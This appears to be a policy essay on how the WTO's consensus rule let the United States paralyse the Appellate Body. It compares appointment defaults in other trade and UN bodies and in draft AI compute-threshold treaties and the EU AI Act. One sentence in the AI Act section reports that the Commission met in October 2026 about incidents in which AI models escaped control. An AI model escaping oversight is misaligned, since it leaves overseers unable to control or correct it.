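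In 1999, WTO members could not agree on a new Director-General, and some called for a vote. The choice would not have changed any government's rights or obligations, but members still refused to vote because they feared the next vote would be on something more important. This is the closest precedent for the Appellate Body deadlock, because it also concerned an appointment and members objected to voting itself.

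Members later softened their position. Pan cites a January 2003 procedure for appointing Directors-General that lets the General Council vote if it cannot reach a consensus. Under the procedure, such a vote would be an exceptional departure from normal practice and would set no precedent. Members have never held one. Outsiders suggested a vote when Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala's appointment was in doubt, but she was appointed without one in 2021. Still, the procedure shows that members can accept voting as a last resort for filling a post if they agree on it in advance, although they made no such provision for judges.

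Wolfe and Ungphakorn also overstate American law when they write that it prevents the government from agreeing to a vote. The statute, in govinfo's *Title 19—Customs Duties*, makes it "the objective of the United States" that the Ministerial Conference and the General Council keep deciding by consensus. The next paragraph requires the US Trade Representative to consult congressional committees before either body votes on certain matters, including interpretations and amendments of the WTO agreements, so Congress expected that votes might happen. The statute is good evidence that the United States would resent being outvoted, but it does not bind the other 165 members.

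The United States, the largest single contributor to the WTO's budget, could also stop paying if it were outvoted. In March 2025 Reuters reported that it had paused its contributions. In May, Wolfe and Ungphakorn linked the pause to an American review of whether to leave international organisations. The United States had not been outvoted before the pause, so keeping consensus had not protected the budget. It has stayed in the WTO and continues to block the joint proposal.

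Gao, who favours a vote, doubts that the United States would leave over one. According to Pan, he thinks withdrawal would be unwise and difficult, because it would require the approval of Congress and raise worries about China's role in the organisation. He also believes the WTO could survive an American exit. That is hard to judge in advance, and governments that export a lot to the United States have good reason not to risk an exit.

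### Vidigal's fire alarm

Vidigal's 2021 article *Loophole or Fire Alarm?* describes the veto over appointments as either a loophole that the drafters left open by mistake or a fire alarm, a deliberate part of the system that members can use when they are dissatisfied with how the organisation is developing.

The case for letting one member block appointments follows from the bargain Vidigal described in 2019. A member that thinks the judges are inventing obligations, as the United States does, cannot correct their rulings alone. But it can block new appointments, which warns the others that the court has lost that member's support. Filling the seats by majority vote would not win it back. Vidigal cites the lawyer Michael Reisman's defence of the veto in the UN Security Council. Reisman thought the Council's legal powers would fail in a confrontation between great powers, and that the UN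 itself would be the casualty.

Vidigal argues, however, that members should declare the veto on appointments a loophole rather than keep it as an alarm, because otherwise blocking appointments could become a regular negotiating tactic. He would prefer them to make this declaration by consensus. His 2020 post opposed having a majority appoint judges under the existing rules, which he thought would "undermine, not preserve" respect for the rule of law.

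He argues that the WTO's decisions carry unusual weight because members reach them by consensus, and that a court's members should be appointed as the treaty prescribes. If a majority set that procedure aside to defend the rules, every government that lost a case could question the judges' right to decide the case. Other governments would also have to consider that they might be outvoted in the next emergency.

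This argument depends on the vote being unlawful, or at least doubtful enough for a losing government to exploit, and the lawyers who favour a vote dispute that. It also seems odd to protect the rule of law by leaving a court empty when the treaty requires members to fill it. But Vidigal has a point about the court's authority. Judges appointed by a contested vote would have to persuade the United States to accept their rulings, and it had already rejected rulings by judges it had helped appoint.

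The fire alarm comparison is harder to defend as a description of what the United States has done. Pan reports Vidigal's suggestion that the consensus requirement is there to keep out any judge whom a member finds unacceptable. That would cover the refusal to reappoint Seung Wha Chang in 2016, which was about his own rulings, but not a refusal to let any selection start, whoever the candidates might be. An alarm should also stop once people respond. In 2019 other members offered changes on nearly every American complaint, and seven years later the United States is still blocking appointments.

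A treaty can survive when its members override a single objector. Vidigal's 2019 article mentions the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. In 1995 its secretariat told Brazil that when only one party objected to a draft decision, the meeting treated the decision as adopted by consensus and recorded the objection. Lawyers call this "consensus minus one". But Vidigal argues that a WTO vote would go much further, since a simple majority could outvote dozens of members.

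By September 2021, when he published his draft interpretation, Vidigal had changed his mind slightly. He now thought members could lawfully use such an interpretation to authorise appointments by majority vote, although he did not believe they ever would. He still saw some value in it, because a government that blocked appointments would know that the others could outvote it. His draft allowed majority votes only after "genuine and prolonged good faith negotiations" had failed.

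### Who gains from the veto

Small countries have their own reasons for defending consensus. In a May 2024 paper to the General Council, Samoa argued on behalf of the African Group and the African, Caribbean and Pacific (ACP) Group that consensus gives every member an equal say, whatever its political power or level of development. Each member has one vote, so these countries could often form a majority, but Pan notes a worry that voting would favour parties with large blocs of votes, and the EU alone has 27. A small country outside any bloc could have little influence in a vote, while under consensus its objection has the same legal force as that of the United States.

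Academics and activists took the opposite view in November 2020, when WTO members were deadlocked over a proposal to waive patent and other intellectual property rules for Covid-19 products. In an open letter to the members of the TRIPS Council, the WTO body that deals with intellectual property, they reminded governments that three quarters of WTO members could pass the waiver. They argued that a demand for consensus should not allow rich countries, which had secured their own access to vaccines, to veto access for everyone else. Members did not hold a vote. A vote on the waiver would have been easier to defend than a vote on new rules, because countries that disliked the waiver could have kept their own patent protection.

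Wolfe and Ungphakorn call it naive to think that consensus protects the weakest members from power. They distinguish the material power of a large trader from the institutional power to block a decision under the rules. Consensus gives every member equal institutional power, but a large trader can use its material power to make a small one withdraw its objection.

Richard Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) argues that when governments in GATT and the WTO bargained within the rules, consensus left nobody worse off and produced roughly balanced results. When they brought in outside power, it "invisibly" weighted the process, and the results could favour the strong. Governments launched trade rounds by bargaining within the rules, but they agreed the binding rules at the end of a round, when power counted for more. Every member still formally consented, so a recorded consensus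 does not show how freely weaker members agreed.

Countries also differ in how long they can sustain a veto, as Ehlermann and Ehring point out in *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005). The United States has blocked appointments for nine years, while a country that depends on American trade or aid would struggle to hold out for months against a decision that Washington wanted.

Small countries can still use a veto when everyone else is eager for a deal. At the ministerial conference in Bali in 2013, Venezuela, Nicaragua and Bolivia withheld their consent until they obtained a paragraph implying that the American embargo on Cuba should end. The African and ACP countries would probably miss this kind of bargaining more than anything else if members began to vote.

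India has used the veto more than most:

| Year | What India blocked | Support for India's position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | The final text of an agreement to simplify customs procedures | Not reported | Members revised an earlier deal on food stockpiles, and India gave way |
| 2024 | A plan for further talks on agriculture | Not reported | No plan |
| 2024 | New rules on fishing subsidies | Indonesia | No agreement by the end of the year |
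| 2024–25 | Adding an investment agreement with 126 participants to the WTO's rulebook | South Africa and Türkiye, more tentatively | Still blocked in May 2025 |
| 2025 | Adding an agreement on e-commerce with 72 participants | Not reported | Still blocked in May 2025 |

(The cases come from Wolfe and Ungphakorn.)

In 2014, India held up the customs agreement, which it did not oppose, until it won concessions on food subsidies, an unrelated subject. The United States is therefore not the only member that uses the veto for leverage.

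In June 2020, India was also among the sponsors of the joint proposal to fill the Appellate Body's seats. If members appointed judges by vote, someone would soon propose adopting the investment agreement the same way, although the WTO Agreement expressly requires consensus to adopt it. India can therefore want the Appellate Body restored and still have a strong interest in opposing a vote. Other sponsors may have reasoned the same way, which would help explain why they keep seeking consensus even though they cannot get it.

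But India's vetoes mostly prevented new agreements, whereas the American veto removed a court that members already had. A government could reasonably defend the first kind of veto and reject the second. Members have not adopted this distinction, partly because they would have to agree on which decisions belong in each category.

In 2005, Ehlermann and Ehring anticipated Lamp's point about members' "underreach". They warned that when members give up on making political decisions, the judges become more powerful than the drafters foresaw, which threatens the judges' legitimacy. This warning weakens the idea that consensus kept members in control of their obligations.

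### "Responsible consensus"

Some members want to keep the veto but discourage its abuse. Singapore introduced the term "responsible consensus" in the General Council in December 2022. India wanted the declaration for the 2024 conference in Abu Dhabi to affirm consensus at the top. Canada reportedly wanted it to say "flexible consensus", and Singapore wanted "responsible consensus". India would accept neither, so the draft stayed as it was.

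In May 2024 Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland and five other members proposed a General Council decision on consensus. Members would have promised to consider the interests of the whole WTO alongside their own, to compromise, and to negotiate on the basis of facts. The African and ACP paper rejected any adjective in front of "consensus" because its sponsors did not want to weaken a rule they believed gave them an equal voice.

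The promises would have been hard to enforce anyway. Wolfe and Ungphakorn point out that India or the United States could easily call its lone opposition responsible and claim to have been flexible because it changed some of its preferred wording.

A more concrete idea is to make members that block a decision explain why. The Sutherland Report, a review by outside experts that the WTO commissioned, suggested in 2004 that a member blocking a widely supported measure should declare in writing, with reasons, that a vital national interest was at stake. South Korea revived the idea in March 2024, when it called for ways to "raise the cost of objection" by identifying the members that block decisions and scrutinising their reasons. The suggestions at a retreat for WTO ambassadors that July again included requiring members to clarify their reasons.

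Wolfe and Ungphakorn doubt that requiring governments to justify a veto would work. Governments may have commercial or domestic political reasons that they will not admit in public. The requirement might deter a small country, but it would not deter India or the United States. It could therefore make consensus less equal by restraining only the least powerful members. The reform would also need consensus to pass, so any government that wanted to keep blocking decisions without explanation could block it.

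A duty to give reasons would have done little to prevent the Appellate Body's paralysis. The United States has already explained its objections at length, in the DSB and in its 2020 report. It could easily have declared that a vital national interest was at stake, since it already argues that the Appellate Body threatened its sovereignty. None of these proposals covers what should happen if a member gives its reasons and keeps blocking.

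Ehlermann and Ehring wanted members to keep seeking consensus, but with a "visible shadow of a vote". A government that refused every compromise would then risk being outvoted, which would be worse for it than having to explain itself. But the threat works only if the other members might actually vote, and the WTO's record since 1995 gives a blocking government little reason to worry.

In September 2026, Trade β Blog's *WTO reform talks from 2022* (2026) described members as broadly agreed on preserving consensus but divided on most details of reform.

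## Would another appointment rule have kept the body working?

Every appointment to the Appellate Body required positive consensus, so its history cannot show what would have happened under another rule. But governments have also objected to experts in other international bodies, under rules that made it easier or harder to exclude them.

The three accounts of the crisis lead to different expectations about those bodies. Lawyers who favour a vote blame the consensus rule, so they would expect a body with a way round deadlock to keep its seats filled even when a powerful government objects. Defenders of consensus expect the objecting government to stop complying, paying or taking part, which would leave the experts in office but with little influence. The United States blames the judges' conduct. If it is right, a government will resist any body that keeps finding against it, and a new appointment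 rule will only move that resistance from appointments to something else.

An objecting government can therefore stop cooperating even if an appointment rule fills the seats. There is much better evidence on whether a rule would fill the seats than on whether the government would keep cooperating.

### WTO panels, which one party cannot block

WTO panels are the closest comparison, because the same governments argue before them under the same treaty. Article 8.7 of the DSU provides a default if the parties cannot agree on panelists. After 20 days, either party can have the Director-General choose them. The Director-General must consult both parties and the chairs of the DSB and the relevant council or committee, but does not need anyone's consent, so a government that rejects every name loses control over who hears the case.

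The treaty text published by the WTO also provides for a list of possible panelists, and the DSB has to approve each new name. One member could therefore stop the list from growing, but this would do little harm because the Director-General can appoint people who are not on it.

WTO panels have kept forming since the last Appellate Body judge left, including the one that ruled on Indonesia's nickel ban. Falls (2022), in *Barriers to Panel Composition in RTA Dispute Settlement*, counts 18 new WTO disputes between December 2019 and June 2022 and notes that the Director-General often helps to appoint panelists.

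GATT had no such default, and Falls finds eight complainants between May 1985 and April 1989 whose panels the accused government blocked or delayed. In one of these disputes, which resembles Brazil's present complaint, the United States had put a 100% tariff on some Brazilian goods because Brazil did not protect American companies' drug patents. Brazil asked for a panel in August 1988, and the United States blocked it until February 1989. By then more than 60 countries had spoken up for Brazil. An argument over the panel's terms of reference then delayed the choice of panelists until September. The United States withdrew the tariff in July 1990 after Brazil promised a patent law, and Brazil dropped its complaint. If the DSB sets up Brazil's new panel on 17 December 2026, Brazil can ask the Director-General to appoint the panelists in early January and should have them by the middle of the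 month.

The United States still appears before panels that it cannot block. It defended its tariffs on Chinese goods, lost, and then appealed to the Appellate Body, which had too few judges to hear the case. The default appointment rule kept the panel seats filled, and the losing government resisted at the next stage where it could act alone, as one would expect from the American account. But the United States could resist there only because the Appellate Body had no default rule for filling its own seats.

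Article 8.7 also requires a Director-General, whom WTO members have to choose. Drafters of later trade agreements have noticed this kind of risk. Under the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, an Asia-Pacific agreement, the WTO Director-General appoints panelists when the parties cannot agree. If the Director-General does not act, a party can ask the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague to appoint them instead. The Secretary-General's office has handled more than 800 such requests since 1981.

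### NAFTA's missing roster

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) joined the United States, Canada and Mexico from 1994. Its Chapter 20 provided for panels of five, which were hard to block only if a standing roster of candidates existed. Each side picked two citizens of the other country, and if a side failed to pick, a draw from the roster filled the place. The three governments had to agree by consensus on everyone on the roster, and its members served for only three years. Either side could reject any candidate not on the roster without giving a reason. With no roster, there were no names to draw, and a government could turn down every candidate.

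The governments were supposed to have a roster of up to 30 people ready by the start of 1994. According to Falls, they had one with 15 names in 1998, which lapsed. They held at least six sets of talks between 1997 and 2004 but did not agree on a full roster until December 2006. That one lapsed in 2009 because the governments neglected it for three years, whereas it took a determined opponent to paralyse the Appellate Body.

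In 2000 Mexico asked for a NAFTA panel on American limits on its sugar exports. No roster existed, and for 16 months the United States turned down Mexico's attempts to appoint panelists. Mexico gave up and retaliated with a tax on soft drinks, which the United States challenged at the WTO. According to a WTO record of the case, Mexico argued that the United States had refused to let the agreed NAFTA forum settle the dispute. The United States won before both the WTO panel and the Appellate Body, although no NAFTA panel had heard Mexico's sugar complaint.

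Jesús Seade, a Mexican negotiator of NAFTA's successor, played down the episode, saying "It has been a problem once." *Mexico's View of the Problems with the NAFTA Panel Appointment Process* (2018) counts the cases in response. Governments filed 18 complaints under Chapter 20 from 1995 to mid-2000, and panels ruled on three. From 2001 to October 2018 they filed four, and none reached a panel. Lester, Manak and Arpas (2018), in *Access to Trade Justice*, likewise find that governments used the procedure much less after the United States blocked the sugar panel.

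The blocked panel was probably only one reason the three governments stopped using Chapter 20, since they brought no cases under it even when they had a full roster from 2006 to 2009. Falls cites Vidigal's finding that they took five disputes to the WTO between 2006 and 2017 that they could have brought under NAFTA. Because the WTO offered them a better court, they lost little by giving up on NAFTA's.

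### The default in the USMCA

The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) replaced NAFTA on 1 July 2020. The first version of the text still allowed a party to block panels, and the Cato Institute complained that it made "no progress at all" on the problem. The first Trump administration, which was disabling the Appellate Body, then agreed with Mexico and Canada on a protocol that made USMCA panels harder to block. The three governments signed it on 10 December 2019, the last day on which the Appellate Body had a quorum.

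Article 31.8 of the *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, as reproduced by Global Affairs Canada, contains the new rule. Each government names up to ten people. If the three governments have not agreed on all of them within a month, everyone they named joins the roster. Replacements join in the same way, and members' terms are no longer limited to three years. Under a separate rule, if the accused government will not take part in drawing lots, the complainant fills the empty places on the panel from the roster and chooses its own citizens for two of them.

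The governments published a full roster of 30 within days of the treaty taking effect, so they never needed the default to fill it. The USMCA Secretariat's *Rosters and Lists for Dispute Settlement Panels and Committees* includes Ujal Singh Bhatia and Ricardo Ramírez-Hernández, two former Appellate Body judges whose successors the United States refused to appoint. It also includes Jennifer Hillman, who argued for filling those seats by a vote.

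Falls found that governments took 41, 46 and 75 days to form the first three panels. All three missed the treaty's deadline of 35 or 40 days, partly because a party can still propose someone who is not on the roster, which can lead to a challenge. Under NAFTA, however, one panel took almost 17 months to form, and Mexico never got the panel it sought on sugar.

It is hard to say how much the default helped when nobody had to use it. A poultry dispute between the EU and the Southern African Customs Union provides better evidence, because one side did use a default. The customs union had not named its panelist, so the EU asked the chair of a joint committee to choose one. Three days later the customs union made its own choice. Governments seem to take part when they would otherwise lose influence over the result. Even so, forming that panel took almost 20 months, because the two sides first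 suspended the process for the pandemic and the EU was slow to use its rights.

Without a default appointment rule, a government can delay a dispute by not naming a panelist. The EU named a panelist for a dispute with Algeria in March 2021. Algeria had not named one by October 2022, and their agreement has no rule for what should happen next.

The USMCA default did not make the United States comply with the rulings that followed. In December 2022 a panel ruled for Mexico and Canada in a dispute about how much of a car must come from North America to qualify for duty-free trade. It agreed with them that an engine or other major part that meets the treaty's test counts in full towards the car's North American content, even if some of its components come from elsewhere (Johnson, *US Ducks Trade Ruling and CUSMA Integrity Takes a Hit*, 2024). More than a year later the United States had not changed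 its practice, and neither Mexico nor Canada had retaliated (Opportimes, *Panel on automotive rules of origin*, 2024). On 26 July 2026 Mexico still considered the ruling not fully implemented (ICPA, *USMCA Joint Review*, 2026).

But the United States has not abandoned the panels. It appointed panelists in the cases against it and brought the third case itself, over Canada's dairy quotas. On 1 July 2026 it declined to extend the USMCA in its current form, which leads to yearly reviews until 2036. National Law Review's *USMCA Joint Review Triggers Annual Reviews* (2026) notes that the United States has not given notice of withdrawal and that the dispute procedures still apply. The American trade representative linked the decision to the agreement in general and to trade deficits, which gives little reason to blame the panels.

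### A panel that lost its mandate

The United Nations panel on North Korea shows that governments can close a body without blocking appointments. The Security Council created the panel in 2009 to investigate breaches of its sanctions on North Korea's weapons programmes. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*, the Secretary-General appointed its eight experts, so no government could veto a candidate. But the Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year, and any of the five permanent members could veto the renewal.

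For 14 years the Security Council renewed the expert panel's mandate unanimously. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, with 13 members in favour and China abstaining. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* (2024) records both sides' reasons. Russia called the panel a weapon of the West that relied on newspaper headlines and poor photographs. The United States replied that the panel had begun to report on Russia's own violations, and South Korea compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid getting caught. The mandate ran out at the end of April.

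The sanctions stayed in force (Associated Press, 2024). They have no end date, so Russia would need a new resolution to lift them, which other permanent members could veto. The panel did have an end date, so Russia could end it by vetoing one renewal. For the same reason, the United States could empty the Appellate Body but not rewrite the DSU. Russia had also tried to attach a one-year limit to the sanctions. If the Council had agreed, Russia could have ended them a year later by vetoing their renewal.

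Concessions did not save the panel, just as they had not saved the Appellate Body in 2019. Malta said the panel's supporters had already agreed to keep the midterm report confidential and to link the renewal to wider talks about sanctions.

Russia had the same veto throughout the 14 years of unanimous renewals, and the United States had been able to block judges for two decades before it began to do so in earnest. Neither rule caused trouble until a powerful government decided that the body was working against it. This supports the American view that a body's conduct matters, but it doesn't show that the conduct was wrong, since the panel lost its mandate for doing its job if the American explanation of Russia's veto is right.

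Russia remained on the Council and kept its veto. CSIS's *Russia's Veto* (2024) describes the vote as arguably the third step in an effort to undermine the sanctions. The United States, Japan, South Korea and eight other countries set up their own monitoring team in October 2024. Like the MPIA, the team did not need the objector's agreement. But it has no authority from the Security Council, so Russia can dismiss its reports as the work of a hostile coalition. Russia made much the same complaint about the UN panel, but that panel's mandate came from a Council that included Russia.

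### The vote on chemical weapons

A dispute over chemical attacks in Syria allows a closer test, because Russia faced much the same investigation under two different rules. In 2015 the Security Council gave a joint team of the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) a mandate to identify those responsible for the attacks. Russia, an ally of the Syrian government, vetoed the mandate's renewal, and the team closed in late 2017.

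In June 2018 the OPCW's member governments gave the same task to the organisation itself. Under the treaty that bans chemical weapons, members should seek consensus, but if they cannot reach it, two thirds of those voting can decide a matter of substance. The proposal passed by 82 votes to 24, with Russia against. The organisation's head appoints the investigators, so governments do not vote on individual names. The team's mandate does not expire each year.

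In April 2020 the new team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks in March 2017. Russia called the team illegal, rejected its findings and voted against the budgets that funded it, but stayed in the OPCW. In 2023 the other members voted Russia off the organisation's executive council.

Russia objected in both cases, and the question under investigation was the same. The investigation ended when Russia had a veto and continued when it did not, which is good evidence that the voting rule decided whether the investigators could work. The comparison is less encouraging about cooperation, since Russia accepted neither the team's authority nor its conclusions.

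### The General Assembly's vote on the AI panel

In the most recent case, the United States objected but had no power to block. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence with 40 members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* (2025) quotes the EU as satisfied that this decision was made by consensus.

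The Secretary-General then had to recommend the members. Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that he chose them from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies. The United States asked for a recorded vote when the list came to the Assembly on 12 February 2026, and the Assembly appointed all 40 by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. Russia, China and America's main allies voted in favour.

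The United States objected to the panel itself as well as to how its members were chosen. Its representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and criticised the selection as opaque. Ukraine objected only to one Russian expert, whose links to a state-owned bank suggested a conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not oppose him without opposing everyone. It abstained and said it still supported the panel.

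If the Assembly had needed positive consensus for appointments, the American objection would have left all 40 seats empty, six months after every government had allowed the panel to be created. The United States might not have objected under that rule, because its objection would have blocked the appointments instead of only registering a protest. But its conduct at the WTO suggests that it might well have objected anyway.

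The United States continued to take part in UN appointments. At the same meeting, the Assembly appointed an American, Paul Hanna, to a UN oversight unit without a vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Two American academics, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, also joined the AI panel, but they serve as individuals, so their presence does not commit their government.

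The panel writes a yearly report that draws together existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. It cannot impose a duty on any government. The vote is strong evidence that a majority rule can fill seats over an American objection, but because the panel has so little power, the vote is almost no evidence of whether the United States would obey experts with real powers.

### Whether the objectors went on cooperating

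| Body | Rule | Who objected | Did it keep working? | What the objector did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO panels | Director-General names panelists if the parties disagree | Any party unhappy with the names | Yes | The United States took part, then appealed into the void |
| NAFTA panels | Roster needs consensus | United States, from 2000 | Hardly used again | Fought Mexico's retaliation at the WTO |
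| USMCA panels | Nominees join the roster after a month | Nobody | Yes | The United States takes part, but Mexico says it has not fully complied |
| North Korea panel | Security Council renews the mandate each year, subject to veto | Russia, in 2024 | No | Stayed on the Council and dismissed the accusations against it |
| OPCW investigators | Two-thirds vote sets up the team | Russia, in 2018 | Yes | Stayed a member and rejected the findings |
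| UN panel on AI | General Assembly majority | United States, in 2026 | Seats filled until February 2029 | Stayed in the UN; it has no duty to follow the panel's reports |

No objector left the organisation in any of these cases. This is some evidence against the most alarming prediction, that a large power would leave if outvoted, but it is weak because none of these bodies threatened the objector as much as the Appellate Body did.

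The defenders of consensus have a stronger argument on compliance. A veto may make a government more comfortable about belonging to an organisation, but there is little sign here that it makes the government obey. The United States has kept duties that a WTO panel found illegal and has been slow to carry out the USMCA ruling on cars, and Russia rejected the OPCW team's work. Neither government was more cooperative where it had a veto. The United States refused to let a panel hear the sugar dispute, and Western governments accused Russia of breaking the North Korea sanctions before it closed the panel that was reporting on them.

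It is harder to judge whether a government outvoted on an appointment would keep paying. Russia voted against the OPCW budgets and lost. The United States paused its contributions to the WTO while it still had its veto over judges and had not been outvoted. The other cases offer no clear test, because governments have many reasons for paying late or withholding money, and a disputed appointment is rarely the main one.

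The position of the other governments changed with the rule. Mexico and Canada have a ruling on cars and could retaliate based on it. The OPCW has a published finding about who used sarin and chlorine. Mexico had no comparable ruling in the sugar dispute, and when it retaliated anyway, it lost at the WTO.

### Applying these rules to the Appellate Body

A small change to the DSU would probably have kept the Appellate Body working. If Article 17.2 had kept each judge in office until a successor arrived, the body would have had six judges on 31 August 2017, when the United States first refused every selection, and would have kept them until they resigned, died or were replaced. The United States would then have needed the other members' agreement to replace judges it disliked. But governments content with the sitting judges could have refused to replace them, and a four-year term might have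 lasted for decades.

The WTO could also have extended Article 8.7 to the Appellate Body, letting the Director-General fill a seat after a deadline. This would have kept the body at seven members, but these appointments matter much more than those of panelists, who hear one case, because an Appellate Body judge serves for at least four years and helps write rulings that later panels tend to follow. Governments would therefore have fought harder over who became Director-General, another post they fill by consensus. Giving the power to an outside official, such as the head of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, would have avoided that problem, but the United States might have objected to a foreign lawyer choosing the judges even more than it objects to the judges themselves.

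The USMCA method would not have worked for the WTO, because it lets each of three governments put ten people on a roster, and the WTO's 166 members could not each put someone on a court of seven.

The OPCW and General Assembly votes are the nearest precedents for filling the seats by majority. But the rules of both organisations plainly allowed a vote, while lawyers still disagree about whether WTO members can vote to appoint judges. So neither case shows how a large power would react to being outvoted under a rule whose meaning it disputed.

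With judges in place, the Appellate Body would have decided the American appeal in China's tariff case. If China had won again, it could have asked for permission to retaliate. The United States might still have kept the tariffs, or it might have left the WTO. The comparisons with other bodies cannot rule out that it would have left, because none of those bodies could authorise retaliation against the United States on anything like that scale.

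The comparisons are not a random sample either. They are well known because somebody objected, or because governments rewrote the rules after a failure. Bodies that work quietly under consensus attract less attention, as the Appellate Body did for its first two decades. The comparisons also miss some failures under consensus because, as Falls points out, nobody can count the complaints that governments never brought because they expected the other side to block the panel. The most reliable evidence comes from the pairs in which the rule changed and the countries stayed the same: GATT and WTO panels, NAFTA and the USMCA, and the two investigations in Syria. In each pair, the experts could work once no single government could stop them.

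The United States consented to all three changes. It accepted the defaults for WTO panels in 1994 and USMCA panels in 2019, and it voted for the OPCW's investigators in 2018. But the two defaults cover panelists who each hear a single dispute, and the investigators examined attacks in Syria. The United States has never accepted a default for a standing court whose rulings guide later cases, and its complaints about precedent suggest that persuading it to accept one would be much harder.

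## Does the warning hold for an AI threshold regime?

No treaty in force limits AI training by a compute threshold, so for now the lessons of the Appellate Body apply only to drafts and to one regional law, the EU's AI Act. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024, contains no compute threshold. The EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have signed it, but it needs five ratifications to take effect, and Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports that only the EU had deposited one by September 2026.

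The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but not about limits on training. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue and open a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither comes with verification or enforcement, so they are not arms control. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the two presidents agreed in November that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes that agreement.

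### Who decides in the treaty drafts

The more detailed of two published drafts, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work on AI far more capable than humans.

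An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. A technical body under the Council would track AI chips, keep a list of permitted training methods, and order a pause if a model in training showed worrying abilities. The Council would appoint the technical body's Director-General for four years, renewable once, and adopt its budget. Both decisions would need consensus, so either government could block them. Appellate Body judges are also appointed for four years, renewable once. Like the DSU, the agreement's article on appointments has no provision for a failure to agree on a successor.

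The Director-General could change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it, and either member could veto it. Under Article XIV, amendments to the agreement itself also need the Council's consensus.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets the ban at the same 10^24 FLOP and would regulate anything above 10^21. Governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits, and would negotiate to create an agency that would later adjust them. But the draft has no voting rule for the yearly meeting and no procedure for appointing the agency's experts. Each government would probably have a veto over changes to its own obligations, because under the general law of treaties an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise.

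Although the two drafts use the same number, they count different things. Miotti's draft defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now train most large models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. A developer could argue that such a training run involves hardly any FLOP as the treaty defines them. The MIRI draft closes this gap by converting operations to their 16-bit equivalent or counting them in the format used, whichever gives the higher total. Number formats will change again, and someone will have to decide how to count the new ones.

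### How the EU can change its threshold

The EU AI Act's threshold triggers duties, not a ban. Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities". Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

A scientific panel advises on which models belong in this category. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. Every member state has at least one national on the panel and none has more than three. But Article 68 of the Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the choice of experts to the Commission, so a government cannot veto one it dislikes.

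The panel can formally warn the European Commission about a model by a simple majority of its members. It cannot impose duties, and the Commission can refuse its requests for information from developers. Still, it is already working on serious matters. The Commission convened a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which models had escaped control.

The Commission must also amend the threshold when technical progress makes it necessary. It does so by a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers that the European Parliament and the Council (the EU's member governments) have given it. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 97*, the Commission consults experts named by each member state, adopts the change and notifies Parliament and the Council. The change takes effect unless one of them objects within three months, a period either can extend by another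 three. Under the EU's founding treaties, an objection requires a majority of Parliament's members or a qualified majority of governments, so one government cannot stop the change alone.

The Commission's power to make these changes, which runs for five years from August 2024, also renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the end. WTO members, by contrast, had to reach a new consensus to fill an Appellate Body seat each time a term ran out.

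The AI Act shows how drafters can write such defaults, but it is weak evidence that great powers would accept them. EU governments had agreed to majority voting and a common executive long before they had to regulate AI, and the United States and China have no such arrangements between them. No dispute has tested the procedure either. The threshold was still 10^25 in July 2026, so no amendment to it had taken effect.

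### What one objection would stop

A threshold regime needs at least five kinds of decision to keep operating. When an objection blocks a decision, the consequences depend on what remains in place.

| Decision | MIRI draft, if the United States or China objects | AI Act, if one member state objects |
|---|---|---|
| Seating the experts | The post of Director-General stays empty | The Commission appoints the panel anyway |
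| Renewing their terms | The Director-General leaves after four years | The Commission can renew them anyway |
| Adopting the budget | The technical body has no new budget | Parliament and a qualified majority of governments can adopt the EU budget; if it is late, spending continues month by month at the old level |
| Changing how to count compute | The old method stays | The Commission can change the method anyway |
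| Revising the threshold | The old threshold stays, and an emergency change lapses after 30 days | The change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects |

As at the WTO, a blocked appointment would do more damage than a blocked rule change, because the MIRI draft relies heavily on the Director-General, who heads the technical body. Proposals to change technical definitions go through the Director-General, who also makes emergency changes and decides which safe uses of AI to exempt. If the budget is annual, an objector could block it without waiting for the Director-General's term to end.

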